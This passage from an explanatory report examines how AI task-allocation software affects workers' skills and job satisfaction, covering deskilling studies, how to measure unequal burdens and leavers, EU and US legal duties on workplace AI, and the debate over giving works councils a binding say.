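A Norwegian trial then found no significant loss when the software was taken away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software, but their results afterwards were not clearly different from those before the AI period.

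The trial was too small to rule out a loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval included a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall seen in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 procedures per phase in each group to detect a five-point change, but the usual formula for comparing two percentages gives about 1,370. The software also hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it.

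Randomised experiments with beginners give clearer results in much less time. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. A few had the AI write the code and then asked it to explain the code to them. They averaged 86% on the quiz, compared with 39% for those who handed over the whole task.

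*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three experiments with 1,222 people. In the larger of the two experiments on fractions, people who had just lost an AI assistant solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for those who never had one. People who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, though participants chose how to use the assistant. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so they can't show what happens to a handler's skills over a year.

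A firm may have good reason to accept slower work now to keep those skills. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) presents an economic model of this choice for workers who perform worse than the AI when working alone. In the model, involving them more reduces today's output but builds skill that the firm will need when the AI fails. Workers value that skill too, so a firm can attract and keep them by involving them more in the work.

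The insurer can check whether handlers' skills are fading by giving each handler a few old claims every quarter, whose correct answers are known, to assess with the software switched off. It should include handlers who rarely judge damage because the allocation rule sends that work to someone faster, since their skills can fade even if they never use AI.

### When the same people get the worst tasks

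Average satisfaction can rise while one person's job gets much worse. Suppose the office receives 40 distressing claims a month, an average of five per handler. A handler would often get seven or eight in a month by chance, but twelve in a month, or eight every month, would mean that something in the rule is sending them to her. She may be good at them, or her colleagues may have exaggerated their dislike of them. The firm should check each person's share of the tasks they rate lowest, as well as the team's average.

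Automation can concentrate work without anyone intending it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, proposed changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment, and the share that got a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The study didn't cover whether reviewers disliked the extra work, but one-word approvals are a sign that people have more checking than they can do properly.

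### When the unhappy people have left

Suppose six of the eight handlers rate their jobs 7 out of 10 and the other two rate theirs 3, for an average of 6. After the software arrives, the two unhappy handlers quit and the other six lower their ratings to 6.5. The average has risen to 6.5, although nobody's job has improved.

If the firm includes the two leavers at their last score of 3, the average falls to 5.6. It should report the figure with and without leavers, and compare each remaining worker's answers only with that worker's earlier ones. It should also count new staff separately, since they haven't experienced the old system.

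### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance. A formula that uses each handler's past speed, errors and preferences is probably high-risk if the software counts as AI under the Act, but a simple queue that gives the next claim to the next free handler probably isn't.

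An employer using a high-risk system will have to assign a competent person to oversee it, keep its logs and inform workers and their representatives before introducing it. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new date for employment systems as 2 December 2027.

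The Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It covers systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice. An insurer therefore can't use software to judge from handlers' voices which calls they enjoy, but it can ask them in a survey. The Act doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover fatigue sensors. EU data protection law still applies to these sensors and to satisfaction ratings that identify a worker. Employers can rarely rely on staff consent under that law, because workers may not feel free to refuse.

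The Platform Work Directive covers delivery, taxi and other work that people get through apps, so it would not apply to the claims office. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to get information about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. The directive also bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state. A platform that asked riders how they felt after each trip and used the answers to assign the next one might break that rule, even if the aim was to make the work more pleasant. Asking riders whether they prefer short trips is probably safer.

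Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, on the Hungarian news site 444, that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a country has passed its own law, so most of the roughly 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU can't yet rely on it against those platforms.

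### Works councils and American states

Works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a firm, already have stronger rights in some countries than the AI Act will create. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, which includes most allocation software. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. French works councils have a right to consultation but no veto. That right can apply even to a pilot. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended AI tools that a company had begun to test before its works council had given an opinion. A firm should therefore consult its works council before a pilot.

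The United States has no general equivalent, and the state rules cover narrower problems:

- **Illinois:** since January 2026, employers have had to notify workers when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline or terms of employment, and may not use it in ways that discriminate.
- **California:** privacy rules due to apply from January 2027 cover larger firms whose software replaces, or largely replaces, human decisions about pay, dismissal or the assignment of work. Firms have to notify workers beforehand and explain the software's role if they ask.
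- **Warehouse laws:** California, New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon require large warehouse employers to disclose quotas, and restrict quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks.

Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 and then postponed it, so a firm there needs to check the current text.

Rules against discrimination still matter when software assigns workers the tasks they ask for. If women in an office tend to ask for phone work, but promotions go to people who assess damage, the software could widen the career gap between women and men. The firm should compare how often women and men get the work that leads to promotion.

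### Whether workers should have a binding say

Bruegel argues that workplace technology reproduces the existing balance of power, so disadvantaged groups bear more of the harm. It wants unions and other worker representatives to have a stronger role when firms adopt AI. The case for making that role binding is that a firm that only has to consult its staff can still do as it likes. For example, handlers might agree to rate their tasks because the firm has promised not to use the ratings in redundancy decisions, but a new manager could later break that promise. If the works council has to approve any change, handlers have more reason to answer honestly, and the firm gets better data.

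Employers can reply that software changes every few weeks, and that negotiating each update would leave them behind their competitors. If output falls, the employer bears the cost, not the representatives who blocked a change. Representatives may also protect the majority at the expense of a few. For example, seven handlers might happily agree to automate the eighth's job. On this view, letting each handler choose between the queue job and the varied job respects workers more than a collective vote.

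The objection about speed is strong for daily assignments but weak for yearly decisions. Individual choice can't settle everything, because the whole office shares one formula and one set of monitoring records. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, reviewed research on European laws that give workers a formal role in running firms. They found zero or small positive effects on both workers and firms, partly because the laws give workers little real authority. These findings suggest that the employers' fears are exaggerated, but also that a formal role alone won't do much for job satisfaction.

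A reasonable division of authority would give workers' representatives a binding say over how the firm uses ratings and monitoring data, the minimum satisfaction the formula guarantees, and the rules for stopping a trial. Within those limits, managers could change individual assignments and install routine updates without asking the representatives.
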